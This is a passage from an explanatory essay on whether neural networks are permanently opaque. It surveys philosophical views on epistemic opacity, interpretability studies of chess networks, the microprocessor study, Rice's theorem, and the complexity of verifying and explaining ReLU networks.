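A team of a million people is a more realistic knower, because they could do the work. If they shared it equally, each person would have 49,000 pairs of sums to do for one token, which would take seventeen eight-hour days at ten seconds a pair. A 300-token answer would take about fourteen years without a day off.

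The team would also make mistakes. At one error per 10,000 steps, it would make about 4.9 million errors in computing a single token, so it would have to repeat much of the work. A rich country could probably still compute a token or two this way. Humphreys mentions reproducing a computation and understanding it together, but the team might reproduce the computation without understanding it any better.

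Gaspard de Prony ran a project of this kind during the French Revolution, organising people to calculate large mathematical tables for the new decimal system. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how each human computer needed to understand only her own step. A leading mathematician oversaw the process and could, in principle, check every part of it. Charles Babbage later modelled his calculating engine on this arrangement.

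De Prony's project had a plan before anyone started to calculate, and somebody knew why each sum was there. The million workers could divide up the calculations for Mistral's model in the same way, with a supervisor telling each of them which numbers to multiply. But nobody could explain what a particular group of sums contributes to the answer, and adding more workers wouldn't change that.

### A person with instruments

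Researchers who study networks have ordinary human abilities, but they work with computers. Stöckler's remark and Humphreys' reply are both about what people could do without computers, so neither quite applies to these researchers.

Humphreys' comparison with atoms shows that a permanent human limit doesn't always prevent understanding. No one can see an atom with the naked eye, but physicists know a great deal about atoms, and scanning tunnelling microscopes produce images of them. Humphreys mentions these microscopes as instruments whose output has to pass through other instruments before people can use it. Similarly, the limits of human arithmetic don't show that people will never understand a network.

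The instruments used to study a model can themselves be hard to understand, however. A researcher who sorts a model's activations with a short program that she can read can check what the program does. But if she uses a second network to explain the first, she has two networks she doesn't understand, and she can learn something this way only if she has good reason to trust the second.

### Following every step

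All three knowers can obtain every step of a run, but none of them understands the model just by having those steps. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge notes the same problem in small networks where people could inspect every part.

Following every step isn't always necessary either. Durán and Formanek compare simulations with mathematics, where people know things about infinitely many numbers without having checked them all. For example, the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*²:

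1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2², 1 + 3 + 5 = 3²

To prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², suppose this holds for some number *n*. Adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)², so it also holds for *n* + 1. Since it holds for 1, it holds for every positive whole number. Even an immortal could never finish checking every case, but a schoolchild can follow the proof in a minute and see why the result is true.

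Nobody knows whether a short account of this kind exists for most of what a large network does. To show that understanding is impossible in principle, one would have to rule out every way of understanding the network, not just following all the steps.

### Newman and badly built software

Programmers have long dealt with software that has too many possible runs to check. In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* (2015), Julian Newman of Birkbeck College argues that such software is opaque when people have built it badly, and that neither its size nor human limits make it opaque.

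Newman was replying to two philosophers of science, Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg. They had argued that when a climate model fails to match the data, nobody can trace the failure to a particular part, so scientists must accept or reject the model as a whole. They blamed parts that constantly interact, clumsy pieces of code that work for reasons nobody quite understands, and features left over from older models. Lenhard and Winsberg considered these normal in modelling complex systems, but Newman saw a failure to follow well-known engineering practices.

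The most important of these practices is to divide a program into parts that people can understand separately. Suppose a program makes 100 independent yes-or-no decisions. It then has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, about 10³⁰, and testing them all at a billion a second would take thousands of times the age of the universe. If the programmers divide it into ten modules with ten decisions each, every module has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. Testing all the modules takes 10,240 tests, plus some checks that they fit together. Newman therefore says that checking every path is impossible but, in well-designed software, unnecessary.

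This works only if each module affects the others in known ways. Newman cites a study of faults in a large program that had gone through several releases. Faults involving more than one component took over twenty times as many changes to correct as faults in a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release.

Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates opacity too. Programmers hide the details of one module from people who work on another, so that nobody has to think about everything at once. But this is hardly a serious problem for Newman, because the details are opaque only in practice. Anyone who wants them can open the module and read them.

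Newman's argument has less clear implications for a program that nobody engineered. Engineers divide a neural network into layers and sometimes into experts, but these divide up the arithmetic, and no one assigned one part to grammar and another to geography. Training keeps changes that reduce the error, much as a programmer in a hurry keeps any fix that works. Later training also starts from the parameters that earlier training produced, as when Mistral gave its model three more weeks of reinforcement learning. By Newman's standards, a trained network could be a very large piece of clumsy code.

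Part of Newman's argument still applies. If size alone doesn't make written software opaque, having a trillion parameters doesn't by itself mean a network will always be opaque. The rest depends on whether training produces parts that people can understand separately, even though nobody planned them. If it does, researchers may be able to find those parts and use Newman's method on them. Otherwise, his remedy comes too late for that network, because he recommends dividing up a program while designing it.

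People may be unable to remove opacity that they could have avoided. A photographer who forgot to focus could have taken a sharp picture, but she may never recover the missing detail from the blurred one. Developers could perhaps train future networks to have more separate parts, with some loss of accuracy, but that would not by itself explain existing networks.

### Alvarado and opacity without a limited knower

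Newman blames opacity on the people who build software, and Humphreys points to the limits of those who try to follow it. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado thinks neither explanation covers every case. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), he argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people involved and would not change if those limitations did. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent.

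One possible example of opacity that doesn't depend on a person's abilities is a computer that overwrites each intermediate number as soon as it has used it. No one can read those numbers after the run, however good their memory or mathematics. A defender of Humphreys could reply that someone able to watch the chip at work would have seen every number, so the opacity still depends on what the person can do. But this reply relies on the kind of idealised knower that Humphreys rejects.

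Even if Alvarado is right about where such opacity comes from, it might not be permanent. An engineer can rerun the program and save the intermediate numbers.

Boge and Paul Grünke come closer to claiming that opacity is permanent. They add a third level to Humphreys' two, calling a process fundamentally opaque if no one can know its relevant elements. According to Boge, opacity at any level may come from the complexity of a system or from the method itself. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, concludes that opacity doesn't in principle prevent scientists from learning from simulations, but that "model-opacity" could be a source of fundamental opacity in machine learning. Model-opacity concerns what people really learn from a trained model, and Grünke illustrates it by comparing a traditional chess program with one based on a neural network. However,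 saying that model-opacity could be a source of fundamental opacity doesn't prove that it is one, and "no one" has the same ambiguity as Stöckler's "in principle" until somebody specifies which knowers and instruments count.

### Mathematical opacity

In "Mathematische Opazität" ("Mathematical Opacity"), a chapter in a German yearbook on the philosophy of technology, Andreas Kaminski, Michael Resch and Uwe Küster look to mathematics for the source of opacity. In their editorial in *Arbeit und Spiel*, Friedrich, Gehring and colleagues (2018) say the chapter is about a new kind of opacity in scientific simulation, which arises when complex technology and mathematics combine. Beisbart reports that Kaminski, Resch and Küster conclude that opacity is peculiar to simulations only in this mathematical sense. Other large technical projects are also opaque, for more ordinary reasons.

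The reproducibility in the chapter's subtitle can fail because computers round numbers. In mathematics, the order in which numbers are added doesn't change the sum. But suppose a machine keeps only three digits of every result and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and the second 0.4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and chips that divide a long sum among many processors don't always add in the same order, so repeating a calculation can give a different result.

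A person could know the equations perfectly, and every part of the machine, and still be surprised by the result. In a long simulation, tiny differences can grow. But engineers can often remove this kind of opacity by fixing the order of addition, though this usually slows the computation.

In a related article, Kaminski argued that people could in principle inspect every aspect of a device such as a digital computer, so simulations become truly opaque only because they entangle technology with mathematics. Boge thinks this is "only half right". He says the makers of a scientific instrument often have only a rough idea of how it works in detail, and rely on measurements, rules of thumb and experience. The uncertainty grows when parts from different makers have to work together, even if there are only a few. Similarly, machine-learning developers adopt many methods because they do well in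 tests, not because anyone has explained them.

Boge's comparison suggests that some of the opacity of neural networks is older and more familiar than people think, but not that it is permanent. Physicists reduce the uncertainties in their instruments where they can, and still learn from their measurements in the meantime.

### Trust without understanding

Durán and Formanek accept that most simulations are essentially opaque to people, in their common-sense meaning of the term, but deny that scientists must therefore distrust the results. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer can't explain the process.

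- If a person believes something about the results of a simulation because of a reliable simulation, that belief is justified.

A simulation is reliable if it tends to produce trustworthy results most of the time. One lucky success isn't enough.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require people to give reasons for believing that the process is reliable, because scientists spend a lot of effort testing their methods. They list four sources of such reasons.

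| Source of reliability | In a simulation | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world | Engineers can check the arithmetic and test the outputs, but they have no equations for the task itself |
| Robustness | Comparing different models to see whether they give the same result | Researchers can compare separately trained networks, which may share mistakes if they learned from similar data |
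| History | Past successes and failures of the techniques | Often short, because companies replace models quickly |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists judge the assumptions and the results | Experts can judge many outputs but did not write the learned program |

Their example of robustness compares two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One simulated individuals and their contacts, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The two predicted very similar timing for the epidemic's peak, but the regional model predicted that a larger share of the population would be infected, by 5–10%. Since the models had different structures, the similar timing was unlikely to be an artifact of either model's design.

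Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they can't measure how much reliability each source provides. They also can't say where the chain of reasons ends, since the methods that establish reliability must themselves be reliable. A simulation that needs random numbers, for instance, depends on another program to generate them.

Beisbart objects that they overlook the difference between validation, which shows whether the results fit the world, and checking the calculation, which is what their own definition of opacity concerns. Symons and Alvarado, in *Can we trust Big Data?*, argue that debates about opacity have neglected how people detect and manage errors. Someone who knows only that a system is usually right may not know how to find the cases in which it is wrong.

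Humphreys later raised the related objection that reliability depends on how serious a system's mistakes are, as well as how often they happen. Suppose two systems are each wrong once in 10,000 cases, but one misstates a person's age by a year and the other names an innocent bystander as a murder suspect. Humphreys argues that a single error as bad as the second can be enough to stop calling a system reliable. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) defends reliabilism against this objection. The objection is especially pressing for neural networks, because it is hard to predict what kind of rare mistakes a network will make without understanding it.

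Durán has also extended computational reliabilism from simulations to algorithms in general. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) contrasts it with attempts to justify an algorithm's results by revealing its functions and variables. Computational reliabilism instead looks for reasons outside the algorithm. A hospital could therefore have good grounds to use a network that reads X-rays even if nobody could explain how the network does it, though the theory does not imply that nobody ever will.

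Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, think that reliability also depends on who uses a system and what is ethically at stake. A network might be reliable when used by a radiologist who notices odd results, but much less so in a clinic where nobody checks them. If people will act on a system's results, they argue, a responsible assessment also needs reasons that the particular person can have for herself. Since one person can rarely assess everything, this typically requires institutions that divide the work. A doctor, for example, may have to rely on colleagues who have tested the network on the hospital's own patients.

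## What full understanding of a program would consist in

A hospital may have good reason to trust a network that nobody understands, but developers usually want to understand their networks too. Whether they could fully understand them depends on what counts as full understanding. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to recover the algorithms that networks have learned, don't always specify what they count as full understanding. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), unexamined assumptions about what makes an explanation good may guide their experiments.

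### Five standards

Insertion sort is a short program that puts a list of numbers in order. It takes each number in turn, starting with the second, and moves it left past every larger number. Given 5, 2, 4, it moves the 2 past the 5 to get 2, 5, 4, and then the 4 past the 5 to get 2, 4, 5. People understand this program by at least five standards, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest.

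| Standard | What a person must be able to do | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Get the output for any input by running the program | Anyone can run it by hand |
| Prediction | Say what the output will be without running the program | If the list is the numbers 1 to 1,000 in a random order, the hundredth number in the output will be 100 |
| Algorithm | State the method in a description much shorter than the program's parameters | One sentence is enough |
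| Intervention | Predict the effect of changing any part | Replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the order |
| Origin | Explain why training, or a programmer, produced this program and not another | A programmer might choose it because it is short, and fast for lists that are nearly in order |

Some changes have subtler effects. If the program moves each item past equal items as well as larger ones, a list of numbers comes out the same as before. But if it is sorting people by age, two people of the same age now swap places.

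A chess network is a much harder case. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela). The full engine also has a program that searches through possible moves, which they left out. The network takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. It has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and, even without the search, is rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

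Leela easily meets the running standard, because anyone can download the network and run it. The prediction standard is much harder to meet, since a person who could predict all of its moves could play as well as it does.

Researchers know part of Leela's algorithm. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't, and looked for signs that the network computes later moves before choosing the present one. Using a simple formula fitted to its activations, they could identify the square where the player should move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. The same method was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random parameters. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and analyze several lines of play, although this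 varies greatly between positions.

Still, Jenner and colleagues write that they don't have a good understanding of the exact algorithms in the chess network they studied. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) divides another strong chess network into features, and three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded. A list of features is a useful start, but describing the algorithm also requires explaining how the features combine to select a move.

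Jenner and colleagues could also predict the effects of some changes. One component of Leela seemed to carry information about the player's next move back to the square of the current move. They zeroed one number in this component, out of about 1.5 million in the network that control how information passes between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to cut the probability of the correct move from, say, 50% to 18%. But nobody can predict what an arbitrary change to Leela's 109 million parameters would do.

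Knowing only part of an algorithm can lead to wrong predictions. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela favoured the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. The look-ahead worked normally, but the later layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the network to counteract this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who knew about the look-ahead but not about the later layers would have expected the winning move every time.

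Less is known about why training produces such algorithms. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a 2022 study of AlphaZero, a system that learned chess without any human games. McGrath and colleagues recorded when human chess concepts appeared during training, and in which layers. The idea of having both bishops, for example, was clearest late in training, in the middle to late layers. The study shows when the network acquired the concept but not why. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have generally described what networks have learned, and have done less to explain how and why the learned mechanisms form.

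A person can meet a stronger standard of understanding, knowing a program's algorithm, without meeting a weaker one, predicting its outputs. For example, a program could play perfect chess by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, assuming that both sides always choose their best move, and picking a move with the best guaranteed result. This is the whole algorithm, but nobody can predict the program's opening move, and no existing computer could finish running it. Conversely, someone with a sealed program that sorts every list correctly can predict all its outputs without knowing whether it uses insertion sort or another method.

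Our understanding of even a very small program can fall short of the stronger standards. The Alignment Research Center reports in *AlgZoo* (2026) that its researchers have failed to fully understand, by their own demanding standard, a network with only 432 parameters.

### Creel's three kinds of transparency

The philosopher Kathleen Creel makes a related distinction in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), where she describes three kinds of transparency:

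- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Creel argues that people can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists, for example, knew what two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to compute. But when one team compared the packages' results for the same calculation, it found coding errors that nobody had noticed. Even perfect knowledge of the code may not be enough. Cosmic rays can flip individual bits in the electronics of telescopes sent up on balloons and corrupt the data, and a scientist could not find that error by examining the algorithm or the code.

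Creel criticises Humphreys for expecting one kind of transparency to provide another. In 2004 he suggested that slowing a computation down enough for a person to examine each step would make it transparent. Creel replies that people can always trace a program's steps, at least in a bare sense, but may still not understand how the steps work together. She has a similar objection to the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who calls a model "simulatable" if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The only path short enough to trace might be one that immediately produces an error message, and tracing that path would hardly make the whole model transparent.

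Developers of a neural network get much of the structural and run transparency with little effort, because they have the code and can trace any run, but they lack functional transparency.

But Creel's definitions require somewhat more than tracing. Structural transparency includes understanding how the code brings about the result, and she points out that a map of a network's parts doesn't provide this when the parts are thousands of neurons. Run transparency can require knowing facts about the data that developers haven't noticed, even though they have the data. Google researchers generated pictures to show what an image-recognition network had learned about dumbbells, and the pictures included arms lifting the weights. The researchers suspected that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without an arm. They could have checked those images at any time, but they had no reason to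 look for arms.

Partial functional transparency is also possible. A tool called LIME fits a simple model to a network's behaviour on inputs similar to one case. If a medical network diagnoses flu, LIME might list sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue as the main factors. A doctor can use this list to judge the diagnosis, but the network does not use such a list in its calculations. LIME therefore helps people predict the network's output in similar cases without revealing its algorithm.

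### A chip with no missing data

Neuroscientists can record only a small part of what happens in a brain, and many hope that more data will lead to an explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this hope in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip that engineers already understood. The chip, the MOS 6502, ran early home computers and the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved its casing, photographed the circuits through a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches.

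A simulator based on this wiring could run three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which Jonas and Kording used as stand-ins for an animal's behaviour. They could record the state of every transistor and wire at every moment. They also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn one. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for instance by adding two stored numbers) and moves on to the next. The part that adds is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

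To imitate brain injuries, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. They found that 1,560 transistors were essential to all three games, 186 were essential to exactly one, and a little under half of the total were essential to none. The 186 perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that happened to matter when that one game started. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might conclude that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*, although the rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the game's program, not in the chip.

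Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors that responded to the picture on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to particular sights. A few switched on more often when the latest dot had a certain brightness, but none of the five they give as examples has a direct role in setting the brightness.

Other methods gave partly correct results. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms much like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for finding which areas influence one another correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction. Another method condensed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory.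 None of these results came close to the explanation that students learn.

Jonas and Kording mention a test proposed by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who held that people understand a system when they can fix it. Their study's results would not help a repairer much, because if all three games stopped working, any of 1,560 transistors could be at fault.

The experiment shows that people can know every element of a machine without understanding it, much as Beisbart's definition of opacity implies. More recordings would not have helped, since Jonas and Kording already had them all. The methods failed to reveal how transistors form gates, adders and registers. People can have this knowledge, since engineers already do. Jonas and Kording blame the methods, and suggest isolating one operation at a time, looking for likely parts such as adders, and searching for structure at several levels. But engineers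 had designed the chip from parts with definite purposes, which better methods could have found. A trained network may not have such clear divisions.

Researchers now study neural networks in similar ways, by disabling components and recording what neurons respond to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this research and neuroscience face the same recurring difficulties in inferring mechanisms from observations. Jenner and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties in their study of Leela. They started from the hypothesis that the network looks ahead, chose positions in which looking ahead should matter, and tested changes that should interfere with it. We therefore learn more about how Leela works from their results than we learn about the chip from the 186 transistors.

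### Understanding the recipe

Kording later proposed a different approach with Timothy Lillicrap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). They point out that people understand the code that creates a network far better than they understand the trained network. This code, which can be less than 100 lines long, specifies the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), the objective (the error score that training tries to reduce) and the learning rule (the way training adjusts the parameters). They argue that, for now, people understand networks best in these terms. Engineers who know these three things can build a similar network for a new task, whereas the trained parameters are of little use beyond the original task.

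Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone will find a short description of a network with broad abilities, because such a network has learned from a complicated world. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Knowledge of everyday objects also includes many facts that don't follow from any rule, such as that balloons are often made of rubber and that clowns often hold them.

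This argument shows that a complete description may have to be long, but not that people couldn't understand it. Like the giant film-review model, a network might use a fairly simple method to combine a huge number of facts. Lillicrap and Kording suggest a demanding test of whether people have found a useful way to describe such methods. People would have to be able to write a powerful program for Go or image recognition directly, without training it.

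Knowing the recipe isn't enough to predict what a given network will do. Lillicrap and Kording admit that nobody can say how a trained network chooses one Go move over another. Leela's training rewards the network for matching the moves that the full engine selects after its search. In the puzzles where the network's later layers override the right answer, Sandmann and colleagues found that this objective would put almost all its weight on the winning move. Someone predicting the network's choice from the objective would therefore wrongly expect the winning move.

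*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes another chess network, with 270 million parameters and a rating of 2750. Its play drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Someone who knew how the network had learned might guess that it would do worse at Chess960, but would have to test it to find out how much worse.

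Networks built and trained in similar ways can learn different algorithms. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, reports that networks trained on algorithmic tasks don't all learn the same method, and that small changes in architecture can cause sudden switches between methods.

A supporter of the proposal could reply that a full recipe also includes the training data, their order and the random starting values, which together determine the network. But even a complete record of training would only partly meet the origin standard, and it wouldn't meet the algorithm standard because it doesn't explain how the resulting network works. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* likewise expects a mathematical theory of learning to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, though it could help explain how mechanisms develop during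 training.

### The comparison with brains

Lillicrap and Kording argue that if a trained network is much harder to understand than its recipe, the same may be true of brains, so neuroscientists should concentrate on how brains develop and learn. Other people use the comparison to defend opaque machines, pointing out that patients trust a radiologist even though no one can trace her diagnosis through her neurons.

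The comparison does show that people rely on one another without full understanding. Friends often predict each other's choices quite well without knowing anything about the brain processes behind them. It would be inconsistent to accept a doctor but reject a well-tested machine merely because nobody can state its algorithm, since nobody can state the doctor's either.

People's lifelong experience of how other people behave is a poor guide to machines. A human chess player rated above 2600 very rarely misses an immediate checkmate, but Leela's network sometimes does, even when one of its intermediate layers has found it. A patient can also ask a radiologist to explain a diagnosis. Her answer may not accurately describe what happened in her brain, but another doctor can check whether the reasons she gives support the diagnosis.

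Developers also have much better access to networks than neuroscientists have to brains, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out. Some of our ignorance about brains therefore comes from missing data and limits on experiments, which don't excuse developers' ignorance about networks. The opacity of brains may justify using a well-tested network before anyone understands it, but not giving up on understanding it.

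Lillicrap and Kording think an image-recognition network must be far easier to understand than a human brain, because researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment they like. But they also think brains might have features that make them easier to understand, such as more separate parts. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks whose connections, learning rule and entire training history researchers know. It suggests that understanding these networks probably wouldn't directly explain how brains work, but that trying to understand them would probably improve the questions neuroscientists ask and the experiments they design.

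## Mathematical limits on explaining programs

Some questions about programs are hard to answer even for developers who have complete access to a network and can run any experiment they like on it. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer certain questions, and that others would take impossibly long to answer in some cases if a widely held conjecture is true. Whether these results prove that nobody will ever understand neural networks, as people sometimes claim, depends on which programs and which questions each theorem covers.

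### Rice's theorem

In his doctoral dissertation of 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about what programs do. A property of a program is behavioural if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs. Returning the square of the input is a behavioural property, but being forty lines long isn't. A behavioural property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem can then be put as follows:

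- For any non-trivial behavioural property, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If that program would stop, the contrary program runs forever, and if it wouldn't, the contrary program stops. When given its own text, the contrary program therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so the procedure can't exist.

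Suppose that someone had a procedure for recognising programs that square numbers. To find out whether some program A stops, she could write a program that takes a number *n*, runs A, ignores the result and then returns *n*². This program squares numbers if A stops, and never returns anything if A runs forever. She could therefore use her procedure to determine whether any given program stops, but Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program. The same argument works for any other property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

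Despite the theorem, people can understand particular programs, such as insertion sort. Programmers also avoid the problem by writing in restricted languages, supplying a proof with a program, or using checking tools that sometimes give no answer. Similarly, a researcher studying the chess network Leela needs a method that works for Leela, not for every possible program.

The theorem does not apply to most trained networks, because its proof needs programs that might run forever, and a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes after the same number of steps. If the network has finitely many possible inputs, someone could answer any question about its behaviour by trying them all.

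A model that runs in a loop may be different, because with unlimited memory it might be able to carry out any program. Rice's theorem would then apply to systems of that type. Chatbots run in a loop, adding each new token to the text before running again, and some systems also save notes in files and read them later. Real computers have limited memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2*ᵐ* possible states, so if it receives nothing from outside, it must stop or start repeating itself within that many steps. But for one gigabyte of memory, 2*ᵐ* is a number with about 2.4 billion digits, so running the machine for that many steps to see which happens is impossible in practice.

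### Forty trillion years

Testing every possible input is impractical even for quite small networks. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible combinations, and a computer that tests a billion combinations a second could check them all in about a thousandth of a second. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the same computer would need about 40 trillion years.

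A cleverer method might avoid most of this work. Computer scientists study this possibility in complexity theory, the study of how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger. They usually call a method fast if the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, rather than like 2*ⁿ*.

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a completed sudoku. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

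### Verifying a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is to determine whether any input within given limits leads to an output within other given limits. For a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, for example, an engineer might ask whether any position of a nearby plane on a collision course would lead the network to advise the pilot to carry on.

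The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a host must choose guests for a party under a list of conditions, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl". Deciding whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions is a well-known NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. If *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 for each person the host invites and 0 for each person the host leaves out, a small piece of network can calculate

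1 − max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*)

This gives 0 if Carl comes without Ana or Ben, and 1 in every other case. With fifty conditions, the network has fifty such pieces and adds up their outputs. The total can reach 50 only if some guest list satisfies every condition, so a fast method for verifying networks would also solve these puzzles quickly. (The full construction has extra neurons that force each input to be close to 0 or 1.)

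Katz and colleagues then verified real networks. They studied 45 prototypes from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 neurons that use the ReLU threshold. For any input, each neuron is either on (above the threshold) or off. For a fixed combination of on and off neurons, the network is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a standard method can solve. This gives a way to verify the network even though inputs such as distances and speeds can take infinitely many values. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

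Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of these combinations. It looks for a solution while temporarily letting some neurons break the threshold rule, then repairs them one at a time. It considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only if it has to repair that neuron repeatedly. Doing this for about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the settings of all the others.

For 42 of the networks, the team proved in under eight hours of computing that the network would never indicate that the way was clear in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about four and a half days, and the program ran out of time on the remaining four. It also ran out of time on a property of a single network, and in another case it found an input for which the network gave the wrong advice. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with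 only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to image networks, likewise notes that the program often doesn't need to split a problem into cases.

Katz and colleagues don't claim that these proofs are absolute guarantees, because Reluplex rounds its numbers. They could prove only for small networks that small changes to any input never greatly alter the output. A proof that a network never gives a particular piece of advice lets people predict part of its behaviour with certainty, but it doesn't explain how the network chooses its advice.

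### Three kinds of model, four questions

A customer whose bank refuses her a loan probably wants a reason rather than a guarantee. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) tests the common belief that decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. It compares how hard it is to answer four questions about the reasons for a model's decisions, across three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

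People can ask for the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. They can also ask for the smallest sufficient reason, which is the shortest list of facts about the input that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Other questions are whether a given list is a sufficient reason, and how many inputs with certain facts in common get a yes.

These questions are easy to answer for the coloured-shapes network. It outputs 1 for a red cylinder, and changing either the colour or the shape reverses that output, so the smallest change needed is to a single fact. The smallest sufficient reason must include both facts. One of the two red objects gets a 1.

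| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this list a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs of this type get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every entry except "fast" names a class of problems that experts believe have no fast method. For problems in coNP, a "no" answer can be checked quickly given a counterexample, here an input that fits the list but gets a different decision. Problems in #P require counting solutions, not just finding one. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain hard even with a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly.

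Linear models are easy to explain because each input contributes separately to the score. Suppose Burrell's spam filter gives an email a score of 0.9, and the sender may only delete words. Deleting "our" removes 0.50 and deleting "click" removes 0.46, which brings the score just below zero. No single deletion is enough, since no word has a larger weight than "our". The sender can always find the smallest change by deleting the words with the largest weights first.

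This doesn't work for neural networks, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Barceló and colleagues show that ReLU neurons can act as logic gates. For instance, max(0, 1 − *x*) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. A network can therefore contain any logic puzzle that can be written as a circuit, and questions about the network can be as hard as the puzzle.

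The results broadly support the common belief but also show that this kind of hardness differs from opacity. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which are among the easiest models to read. Anyone can get a sufficient reason from a tree by listing the answers that led to the decision, although a shorter list might exist. People can understand a model without knowing the shortest explanation of each decision.

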